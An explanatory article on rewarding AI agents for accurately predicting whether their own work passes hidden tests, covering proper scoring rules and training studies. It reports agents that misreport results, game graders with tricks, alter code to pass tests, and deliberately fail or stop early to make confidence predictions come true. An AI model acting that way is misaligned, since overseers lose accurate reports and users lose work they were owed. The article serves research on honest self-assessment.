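# Rewarding AI Systems for Accurately Predicting Whether Their Own Work Succeeds

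## What it means for an AI system to judge its own work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. When it stops, it hands in a result and claims, explicitly or implicitly, that the work is done. People who use agents rely on that claim, because checking everything themselves would take much of the time they hoped to save. Several research groups have therefore begun training agents to make this claim accurately. The agent states how likely its work is to succeed, automatic checks determine whether it succeeded, and the agent receives a higher reward the closer its estimate is to the result.

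*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) traces one claim of success from the request to the verdict. The benchmark gives an agent twenty requests in a row on the same open-source Python project. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent still has its earlier code but doesn't remember why it wrote it. In the lkml project, the second request asked for a function that writes a named dictionary as text: the name, a space, an opening brace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote that function, and it passed. The fourth request asked only for a matching function for lists. The agent wrote it, tried the two examples in the request and ran the project's test suite, where two old tests failed because they expected a colon after the name. The agent confirmed that both tests had failed before it changed anything, took the missing colon for a leftover bug and added it. It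 then reported "All 87 tests pass" and submitted its work.

The list function worked, but two of the checks the benchmark ran afterwards failed because of the colon. Both still required the format from the second request. Nine other models passed the same request on the first attempt, and Fable 5 passed it in five of eight attempts.

The finished code is the agent's submission. The checks that ran afterwards are hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent cannot see while it works. In this benchmark, they come from tests that the project's own developers wrote. As far as the record shows, the agent's statement about the 87 tests was true, but passing those tests did not mean the work was right.

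That step fails easily, because a test can pass for reasons unrelated to the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a date-formatting routine and then tests that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the broken code, since the bug concerned regional date formats. Xu and Wu took the checks that agents had run during 643 repair attempts and reran them on the unrepaired code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46% gave no information about whether the bug was gone. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change over time, found that among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of those that ended on a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests, against 47.9% of those that ended on a failing one. Choosing better tests helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working*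 (2026) covers 893 runs of a Qwen model. In some of these runs, the agent ran the test file that contained the hidden tests and saw it pass, but 28% of the resulting patches still failed.

### Why a reward for passing leaves the report alone

Developers train agents in part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Suppose the score is 1 when the hidden tests pass and 0 when they fail, and some piece of code has a 30% chance of passing. An agent that submits it scores 0.3 on average, whether its message is confident or warns that the code may fail. An agent that instead stops and admits that it could not finish scores 0. The message doesn't affect the score of a submission, so training doesn't encourage accurate messages, and it discourages agents from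 admitting failure instead of submitting.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides some evidence that learning a task does little by itself to make a model's stated confidence informative. Hathidara trained a small open model on recorded runs through a simulated shopping site. When the reward covered only the task, meaning reproducing the recorded actions, the model stated higher confidence on steps from successful runs than on steps from failed ones about 56% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, before training. With any of six rewards for the confidence itself, this rose to between 82% and 88%. Part of the gap arose because the model trained on the task alone wrote a readable confidence figure in only 56% of samples, and Hathidara treated missing figures as 50% confidence.

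Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the example of a hard programming problem where a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick has the higher expected reward. In lkml, by contrast, the agent failed the hidden tests, gained nothing by its report, and misled only the reader. The audit codebook of *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trained a small coding agent, lists the two faults separately. It counts digging the hidden tests out of a coding project's later history as hacking, but classes a message that claims the tests pass, when the run never shows them passing, as "reporting integrity, not score manipulation". One agent can do both, and a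 reward for accurate prediction would not catch the trick when it works, since the tests do pass.

### What an agent can report

The simplest way for an agent to judge its own work is to say whether the work succeeded, yes or no. Submitting the work usually counts as a yes, whatever the closing message contains. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a training method, also lets the model answer that it is uncertain.

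An agent's success estimate is the probability it gives that its submission will pass the checks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates from agents that reviewed patches written by the same or another model. One patch, for the book catalogue OpenLibrary, added a single line so that searches would return a new identifier. One reviewing agent found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of passing. Another, instructed to look for bugs, noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier from the output and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The two probabilities show how far the reviewers disagreed, while yes-or-no answers with a 50% threshold would have shown only that they disagreed.

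Even an accurate probability of success doesn't show which part of the work is wrong. A partial-completion report does, because in it the agent lists which of the task's requirements it has met. This is useful for a common kind of failure. Cuadron and Gupta had a model sort 4,787 failed requests by cause, and about one in seven failed because part of the request was left undone. They treat these labels as only indicative, since no person checked them. For a submission like this, a 10% estimate of success is accurate, but it tells the reader less than a statement that the third requirement is missing.

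A confession, as Barak and colleagues use the word, is a second output in which the model reports on its own conduct. The model writes it after its answer and is rewarded only for its honesty, so admitting a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the answer. In their example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length, and this worked on an automated judge that counted badly. In its confession, the model listed the alternating lengths as a requirement it had not met. Confessions overlap with partial-completion reports, but they also cover conduct that hidden tests can't detect. For example, if code passes because the agent wrote in the expected answers, the agent should give a high success estimate and also confess.

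### Being wrong and misreporting

An agent that submits broken code and claims it works may be mistaken, or it may be contradicting its own evidence. A mistaken agent lacks information and needs better tests or judgement, whereas an agent that misreports already has the information and needs an incentive to report it.

Researchers can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they rely on the output of its commands. Cuadron and Gupta found that 59% of failed submissions by ten models came after the agent's chosen tests had run cleanly, which looks like honest error. In a separate sample of 300 failures from five models, at least 43 (14.3%) came after the agent's own output had named a test that later failed in the hidden checks, with no sign that it had passed in between. These 43 are only possible cases of misreporting, because an agent can see a failing test and honestly attribute it to someone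 else's earlier mistake, as Fable 5 did with the colon. The count also includes failures whether or not the agent's closing message claimed success.

A model can also state every fact correctly and still draw too broad a conclusion. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave two models records of test runs and asked for a verdict and a statement of what the verdict covered. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but sixteen of those responses misstated facts from the record, and another eleven stated the facts correctly but claimed more than the record supported.

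A reward based on hidden tests depends only on the agent's predicted chance of success and the outcome. If the work fails, an agent that predicted 85% gets the same penalty whether it was confused or had seen the failure. Such a reward might improve reports by getting the model to report what it can already detect or by teaching it to detect more, and the score alone doesn't show which. Rewards for confession seem to rely on what the model already knows, since Barak and colleagues report that models more often fail to confess lapses caused by confusion than intentional ones.

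### Four terms for judging estimates

The base rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes. On the 100 programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, GPT-5.2-Codex had a base rate of 35%.

Overconfidence is the amount by which the average success estimate exceeds the actual success rate. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed that model's patches and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, about 38 percentage points above the actual rate.

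Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of ten submissions a 70% chance of passing, about seven should pass.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to submissions that succeed than to those that fail. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers scored 0.58 on this measure, which means that when one good patch and one bad patch were picked at random, the reviewers gave the good one a higher estimate slightly more often than chance.

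An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its patches are likely to succeed. If GPT-5.2-Codex answered 35% every time, it would be well calibrated over the whole set, but its answers would not help anyone decide which patches to check. The base rate also affects how to interpret other figures. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of automated code review, found that when an AI-written test failed on the old code and passed on the patch, accepting the patch was correct only 30% of the time. About 26% of all the patches in that set were acceptable, so the passing test added very little information.

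### The loop

In each cycle of the proposed training, the agent attempts a task, submits its work, and estimates its chance of success before seeing any result. Hidden tests then determine whether the work passes, a formula scores the estimate against the outcome, and the learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the model. The formula must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the agent gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. If Fable 5 had given its lkml submission, which failed, a 95% chance of success, it would have lost nearly the whole score for accuracy. At 40%, it would have lost much less.

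In Hathidara's experiments, an agent acting in a simulated household makes six attempts at each task and states its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Every estimate is scored against whether the attempt succeeded. An attempt earns reward for doing better than the average of its group of six, and each step earns additional reward for the accuracy of its estimate, also relative to the group. If the agent were rewarded only for accurate estimates, it could earn reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating low confidence, which is known as confidence reward hacking.

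Other designs change one part of this setup. *Prospective Hindsight* weights each training attempt by whether its outcome contradicted the model's prediction, rather than rewarding the prediction directly. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) studies single answers and uses an outside AI judge instead of hidden tests. The model scores its own answer on five qualities and earns reward for matching the judge. A reward that rose linearly with closeness to the judge's scores was a weak choice there, because a model can earn most of it by always guessing near the judge's average.

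The cycle is only as reliable as the test that decides whether the work succeeded. Gao describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites, in which the task was to make an explicit "flush" command push waiting text to the output. The agent instead made every write operation flush and left the command doing nothing. The official test wrote some text, called the command, wrote again and then checked only that a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed. If the agent had estimated a 95% chance of success, it would have earned almost the maximum score for its prediction, even though it had not completed the task.

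Several kinds of evidence help show whether the cycle works, and they build on each other in a rough order. Mathematics comes first because it determines what a given reward encourages, including in cases of deliberate failure and reports on half-finished work. The measurement tools come next: statistics for grading estimates, and audits of how often hidden tests reject good work or accept bad work. Experiments on existing models show how much they can predict about themselves before anyone trains them to, while logs of agents at work show what they claim without being asked. Only training experiments can show that rewarding accuracy changes the reports. These experiments started with single answers and have recently moved on to agents that take actions. Studies of people judging their own work provide a comparison. The practical test is whether a reviewer who has time to check only some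 of the submissions finds more of the bad ones by starting with the lowest estimates.

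## Theory: scoring rules that reward an honest probability

Suppose an agent has finished a piece of work and can no longer change it. The work has some chance p of passing the hidden tests, and the agent states an estimate q of that chance. The outcome Y is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails, and a formula computes the agent's reward from q and Y. The designer needs a formula that gives the agent the highest average reward when it states q = p.

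The probability p that a model's work succeeds reflects the model's uncertainty, which comes from its limited information and computing time. The same code usually gets the same result each time, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, notes that an answer is already right or wrong once the model has given it. If an agent cannot tell ten patches apart and six of them pass, then p is 0.6 for each.

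### The Brier reward

The best-known formula comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", meaning forecasting what scores well instead of what they expect. His score adds up the squared errors of the stated probabilities, so lower is better. It runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the errors for both rain and no rain. In his example of ten occasions, three of them with rain, a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.42, and one who always rules out rain scores 0.60. The ten actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

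For an agent and its hidden tests, the same idea gives the reward 1 − (q − Y)². With probability p the submission passes and the agent receives 1 − (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it fails and the agent receives 1 − q². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p + 2pq − q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the submission. The agent's statement affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent earns the most by stating its honest estimate.

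If a submission has a 60% chance of passing, an agent that states 0.6 receives an average reward of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, while an agent that states 1 receives 0.76 − 0.4² = 0.60.

Squaring the error matters because a reward based on the absolute error, 1 − |q − Y|, would encourage exaggeration. Its expected value is 1 − p + (2p − 1)q, a straight line in q, so it is highest at q = 0 or q = 1. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.52, while stating 1 gives 0.60. An agent trained this way would claim certainty for both a submission with a 60% chance of success and one with a 95% chance, so a reviewer could not tell which was more likely to succeed.

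A language model writes its estimate as text, usually a whole percentage, so it often can't state p exactly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove that this does little harm. They apply the squared error to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible percentage, and the best policy is always to write the percentage nearest the true chance. If the true chance is 0.667, the model should write 67%. Rounding lowers the expected reward by at most 0.000025.

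### Proper scoring rules in general

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes their expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected score. A reward for passing alone, which ignores the agent's message, is proper for a fixed submission but not strictly proper. Every message earns the same reward, so training requires a strictly proper rule instead.

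The Brier reward is one of infinitely many rewards that make an honest probability the agent's best choice. Each comes from a curve G, over the probabilities from 0 to 1, that bends upward everywhere. When the agent states q, the straight line that touches G at q sets the reward. The line's height at 1 is the reward for a pass, and its height at 0 is the reward for a fail. If the true chance of a pass is p, the expected reward is the line's height at p. The line lies below G everywhere except at q, so the expected reward is highest when q = p. For the Brier reward, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p).

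John McCarthy stated the general result in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it well beyond events with a few possible outcomes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage wanted to use such rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. He also found a symmetry property that singles out the Brier score. Suppose a proper rule for a yes-or-no event gives the same penalty for misstating a probability of 0.6 as 0.7 as for misstating 0.7 as 0.6, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities. The penalty must then be proportional to the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities.

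### How the rules treat a confident mistake

Two other strictly proper rules are common. The logarithmic rule gives a reward of ln q for a pass and ln(1 − q) for a fail. Its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The spherical rule gives q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a pass and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a fail. Dividing by the square root turns the pair (q, 1 − q) into a vector of length one, and the expected reward is largest when that vector points in the same direction as (p, 1 − p).

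The rules differ most when an agent is confident and wrong. This is what each pays when the submission fails:

| Stated chance of passing | Brier reward | Spherical reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.55 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

The Brier and spherical rewards never fall below zero, so a false claim of certainty is penalized only slightly more than a false claim of 99%. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, which makes it awkward for training because many algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group. In a group of six, for example, five submissions might pass with estimates between 85% and 95%, earning between −0.16 and −0.05, while the sixth fails after the agent claimed 99.99%. The sixth earns −9.2 and lowers the average to about −1.6. The other five then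 all score far above the average, and the small differences between them have little effect. Models do write estimates of exactly 100%, and one of those on a failed submission would leave the group with no usable average.

The usual way to keep the penalty finite is to cap the estimate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, treating any estimate above a fixed limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of 99%, the agent no longer has a reason to distinguish 99% from 100%. Even with the cap, Wu, Liu and colleagues found that training with this rule was more stable under a different algorithm from the one they used for the Brier reward. Damani and colleagues show that adding an unbounded rule to a reward for correct answers can make a wrong answer the better choice for the agent, which is another reason to prefer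 bounded rules.

A weakness of bounded rules is that they give little reward for precision near the top of the scale. An agent with a 90% chance of passing that states 99% loses 0.008 per submission on average under the Brier reward. The learning algorithm has to detect this small loss even though the reward differs by 0.98 between a pass and a fail. Under the logarithmic rule, the same exaggeration loses 0.14 on average, against a pass-fail difference of 4.6. Relative to the pass-fail difference under each rule, the logarithmic penalty is nearly four times as large.

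### Thresholds for answering

There is another way to reward honesty, which doesn't ask for a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*, start from a model that may either answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns

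p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average. That is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 for errors, and a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. With p = 0.6, answering earns 0.2 under the lower threshold and −0.6 under the higher one.

Ordinary grading, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, is the case t = 0. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used benchmarks gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, is one of the other nine and gives a wrong patch the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

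The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 per error, it scores −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. The penalty can also determine whether a change to a single model looks like an improvement. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

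The right threshold depends on the user. As Kalai and colleagues point out, making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. This is unnecessary if the model states a probability, because each user can then apply their own threshold to it.

### From many thresholds to one probability

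Wu and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related. They have the model give an answer and a probability q, and score it as though it had faced every threshold t at once. The answer counts as given wherever q is at least t and as withheld otherwise.

They begin by rescaling the payments for each threshold to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This doesn't change the best choice at any threshold, but it prevents the penalty from growing without limit as t approaches 1. Then they average over all thresholds, weighted equally. If the answer is right, it earns 1 for every t up to q and 2t − 1 for every t above q:

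q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)².

If it is wrong, the total is −q + (q − q²) = −q². The formula Y − (q − Y)² covers both cases, and it is the Brier penalty plus one point for being right.

The averaging also explains why exaggeration lowers the expected reward. An agent with p = 0.6 that claims certainty in effect answers at every threshold t from 0.6 to 1, where abstaining would have given a higher expected reward. The difference is 2(t − 0.6) at each of these thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it is 0.16, the same amount the exaggerating agent lost under the Brier reward.

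Unequal weights produce other rules. Wu and colleagues obtain a logarithmic rule by putting most of the weight near 0 and 1, with cut-offs at both ends, and they note that any weighting with no gaps gives a strictly proper rule. If all the weight is on a single threshold, the agent's estimate only needs to be on the correct side of it. With a threshold of 75%, for example, estimates of 76% and 100% earn the same score. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions the estimate should inform.

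### What the proofs assume

The derivations above all treat the submission as fixed. In training, an agent also influences what it submits, which makes confidence reward hacking possible. Adding a point for passing, as in Y − (q − Y)², changes which submissions are worth making but preserves the incentive for an honest estimate, because the extra term doesn't involve q.

The proofs also assume that Y is correct. If the hidden tests accept all good work but also a quarter of bad work, an agent whose work is right 60% of the time maximises its expected reward by stating 70%, the probability that its work passes the tests.

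The proofs identify the best policy but do not show that a model will learn it. Wu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, directly on the threshold reward, with a randomly chosen threshold and the matching penalty written into the prompt for each maths problem. In theory, the model should have refused more often as the threshold rose, but its refusal rate hardly changed in tests on competition problems. It also refused too often at t = 0, where refusing can never score higher than answering, and was often less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues attribute these problems to the noise that random thresholds add to the reward, so they switched to stated probabilities.

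Explaining the rule to a stronger model isn't enough either. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score each SimpleQA answer. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models knew the scoring rule, but they either misjudged p or failed to act on it. A reward for accuracy has to correct both faults using individual pass-or-fail outcomes, because the agent never observes p. It has to work out from many such outcomes which kinds of work tend to fail.

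## Theory and test: agents that fail on purpose to make a prediction come true

When an agent can choose what it submits and is rewarded only by the Brier score, its best policy is to fail on purpose. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of passing earns 0.76 on average, while submitting an empty file and predicting a 0% chance of passing earns 1 every time.

An honest agent with probability p of success has an expected reward of 1 − p(1 − p). This is lowest, at 0.75, when p = 0.5 and rises to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, so the agent gains by making either success or failure more certain. On a hard task it can't guarantee success, but it can fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards rule out this confidence reward hacking and trained small models to see whether it happens.

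### Adding a reward for passing

Damani and colleagues add a point for passing, which makes the reward Y − (q − Y)², so an honest agent expects p − p(1 − p) = p². This expected reward rises with the chance of passing, so any submission that might pass has a higher expected reward than deliberate failure, which earns 0.

Adding a reward for success removes the incentive to fail on purpose only if the Brier term's weight is small enough. With a weight of 2, the reward is Y − 2(q − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and q is the agent's predicted chance of success. An agent that makes an honest attempt and reports its true chance of success, p, expects p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, it earns −0.08 on average, while an agent that predicts failure and fails deliberately earns 0. For any weight k above 1, deliberate failure is the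 better choice when p is below (k − 1)/k. A developer who wants an agent to give up on near-hopeless tasks could set the weight to 1.25, which makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of success is below 20%.

The logarithmic rule is worse in this respect. With one point for passing, the total reward is 1 + ln q for a pass and ln(1 − q) for a fail. An agent then gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose on any task where its chance of success is below about 65%. A smaller weight on the logarithms lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero, because ln q has no lower limit.

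### The conditions for a reward that agents can't game

In Tan and colleagues' setup, an agent that states confidence q receives a reward of f(q) if its work passes and g(q) if it fails. They require three properties. First, f must rise and g must fall as q rises. Second, the rule must be proper. Third, an honest agent's expected reward, pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), must rise with its probability of passing, p, which they call best effort.

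For smooth curves, these properties reduce to a short test. The slopes must satisfy f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q, and this common value must never be positive, which makes honest estimates the best policy. The curve f must also be at least as large as g for estimates close to 0, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose.

This is because, under a proper rule, an honest agent's expected reward changes with its probability of success p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for passing and failing when it states p. The gap never shrinks as p rises, so if it is not negative at p = 0, it is not negative anywhere. For a Brier term of weight k, the gap at p = 0 is 1 − k, so k must be at most 1 to keep the gap from being negative.

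With a weight of 2, the gap is negative only when p is below 0.25, but deliberate failure brings more reward than trying whenever p is below 0.5. An agent with a 30% chance of success therefore gets more reward if it improves its work a little, and more still if it fails on purpose. Which of the two it learns may depend on what it happens to try during training.

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward passes the test exactly when it is an average of Kalai and colleagues' threshold payments under some weighting, plus fixed amounts for a pass and a fail, with the amount for a pass at least as large. This helps explain why the cheat fails. An agent that submits junk and states 0% in effect abstains at every threshold, which earns 0, while an honest agent answers only at the thresholds where answering earns more than 0 on average.

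### What small models learned to do

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) on four sets of questions, and repeated parts of the experiment on Qwen 3 (4 billion) and a small Gemma 4 model. Each model gave an answer, then its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Two of the sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain maths problems. The third, HotpotQA, asks questions about ten short texts, two of them relevant. The fourth is a version of HotpotQA with two texts deleted from each question. Easy questions lost two irrelevant texts, medium questions lost one relevant and one irrelevant text, and hard questions lost both relevant texts, so the model could only answer those from memory.

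The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 after training with six of the rewards.

| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 65.7 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 | 32.3 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Passing + Brier, weight 2 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
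| Passing + logarithmic, weight 1 | 64.7 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Passing + Brier, weight 1 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 | 31.2 |
| Passing + logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 31.4 |

On all four sets, the model stopped getting answers right when trained with the Brier reward alone or the logarithmic reward alone. When the reward added a point for passing and weighted the Brier term at 2, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, relative to training for correctness only. The logarithmic reward with weight 1, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. At the end of such a training run, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

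When both relevant texts are missing, a user may well prefer "Unknown" to a guess, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should encourage that answer. But a coding agent with the same habit would stop trying on hard tasks and report this accurately. The problem can be hard to notice because the model's overall accuracy may rise even as it gives up on some questions.

Accuracy doesn't fall everywhere the theory allows it to. On hard BigMath questions, the model answered about a third correctly, well below the break-even point of 50% for a Brier weight of 2, yet it lost almost no accuracy. One possible reason is that the model overestimated its chances. Its average confidence on these questions was about 46%, and at that level giving up increases the expected reward by only 0.04. On DeepMath the same reward wiped out accuracy, even on easy problems that a model trained for correctness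 gets right 53% of the time.

The Brier reward with weight 1, the one covered by the theory's guarantee, kept accuracy within about two points of the correctness-only model in every column. Tan and colleagues report broadly similar results for the other two models. These tests used small models that give single answers, so they confirm the arithmetic of the rewards but don't show how a coding agent would respond after hours of work.

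### Rewards that lean towards caution or boldness

Rewards that pass the test still differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. Tan and colleagues built a range of rewards on either side of the symmetrical Brier reward, from the reward for passing only to a hybrid that gives q for a pass and q + ln(1 − q) for a fail. With a true chance of 50%, an agent under the hybrid loses 0.055 in expected reward by predicting 70% but only 0.032 by predicting 30%. The hybrid would suit a developer for whom a false claim of success does more harm than an unnecessary review.

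On BigMath, the trained models roughly followed this order. The model trained only on correctness overstated its chances by 32 points on average, the one trained with a reward near the bold end by 18, and the one trained with the Brier reward by 2. A model trained with one of the cautious rewards understated its chances by 4 points. The hybrid reward should have produced the most caution, but its model's estimates were almost exactly right on average.

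On DeepMath, the model trained with the hybrid reward solved 33% of easy problems and 23% of medium ones, compared with 53% and 39% after correctness-only training. The hybrid meets every condition for a reward that agents can't game, so deliberate failure doesn't explain the loss.

### Less reward for effort on hard tasks

A possible explanation follows from the same mathematics, though Tan and colleagues did not set out to test it. Under plain correctness, which rewards only passing, raising p by one point always raises the expected reward by one point. Under the Brier reward, whose expected value is p², the gain is 2p per point, which is smaller than under plain correctness whenever p is below 0.5. Working longer to lift the chance of passing from 10% to 20% gains 0.10 under plain correctness but only 0.03 under p². Lifting it from 80% to 90% gains 0.10 under plain correctness and 0.17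 under p². An agent with limited time, or a penalty for long runs, should therefore shift its effort towards tasks it has nearly solved. Under the hybrid, the gain per point is −ln(1 − p), about half the Brier gain on the hardest tasks.

If this matters in practice, the Brier reward should lower accuracy on hard problems but not on easy ones. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B both ways and tested it on maths and programming problems, some from the American competitions AMC and AIME. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

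| Test set | Passing only | Passing + Brier, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| MATH-500 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 27.8 | 24.8 |

In seven of the eight rows, the Brier reward helps above 50% and hurts below it, as the derivation predicts. The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. When Ma and colleagues measured the correctness-only model's confidence from its word probabilities instead of asking for a number, its maths scores were higher and the Brier-trained model trailed it on all five maths sets. The gaps were still by far the largest on the two AIME sets, but each of those has only 30 problems. Tan and colleagues also found that the Brier reward's losses were relatively larger on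 hard questions than on easy ones, but most were only a point or two, and one cautious reward beat correctness-only training on hard BigMath problems.

The standard training algorithm that Ma and colleagues describe divides the rewards in each group of attempts by their spread, so shrinking every reward on a hard problem by the same factor would change nothing. Variation in the stated confidence could still do harm. If the gap between a pass and a fail is only 0.2, differences between the confidence estimates can outweigh it. Tan and colleagues left out this division, so the smaller gain from effort applies directly to their models.

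Ma and colleagues give a different explanation. They prove that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, the change that most improves its accuracy and the change that most improves its calibration point in opposing directions. The accuracy change makes correct, confident answers more frequent, while the calibration change makes confident answers rarer. Both explanations imply lower accuracy on hard problems, where models are most overconfident, and the published figures don't distinguish between them.

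### Predictions that influence the work

An agent can also make its success easier to predict without failing on purpose. Suppose it can solve a task in two ways. One passes 70% of the time, and the agent can't tell beforehand whether it will. The other passes only half the time, but the agent can run tests that show for certain whether it will pass. Under Y − (q − Y)², the agent expects a reward of 0.7² = 0.49 from the better approach. With the worse one, it predicts either 100% or 0%, is always right, and averages 0.50. The best-effort condition doesn't prevent this, because it compares submissions only by their chance of passing, not by how much the agent can find out about them.

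The reward also has the benefit of encouraging agents to test their work. If an approach passes 60% of the time, an agent that checks its work and learns the result has an expected reward of 0.60 instead of 0.36, even if it has no time left to fix any problems.

An agent can also increase its reward by stopping early. Under the Brier reward alone, an agent that improves its submission from a 10% to a 40% chance of passing lowers its expected reward from 0.91 to 0.76, so it gets more reward by stopping at 10% and reporting that probability. With the added point for passing, further work raises the expected reward again, but only by the small amounts above, which a modest time penalty can cancel.

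Estimates made during the work cause a different problem, because the agent can still act on them. Suppose it states 20% at each of ten steps, and its total reward is one point for passing minus all ten squared errors. A pass then earns 1 − 10 × 0.64 = −5.4 and a fail earns −0.4, so the agent gets more reward by failing. If the designer averages the errors instead of adding them, a pass earns 0.36 and a fail −0.04. Passing again earns more than failing, but by 0.40 instead of a full point. Hathidara's agents state their confidence at every step. Whether such a design has this problem depends on whether the reward for an early estimate also affects how the model learns to take later steps.

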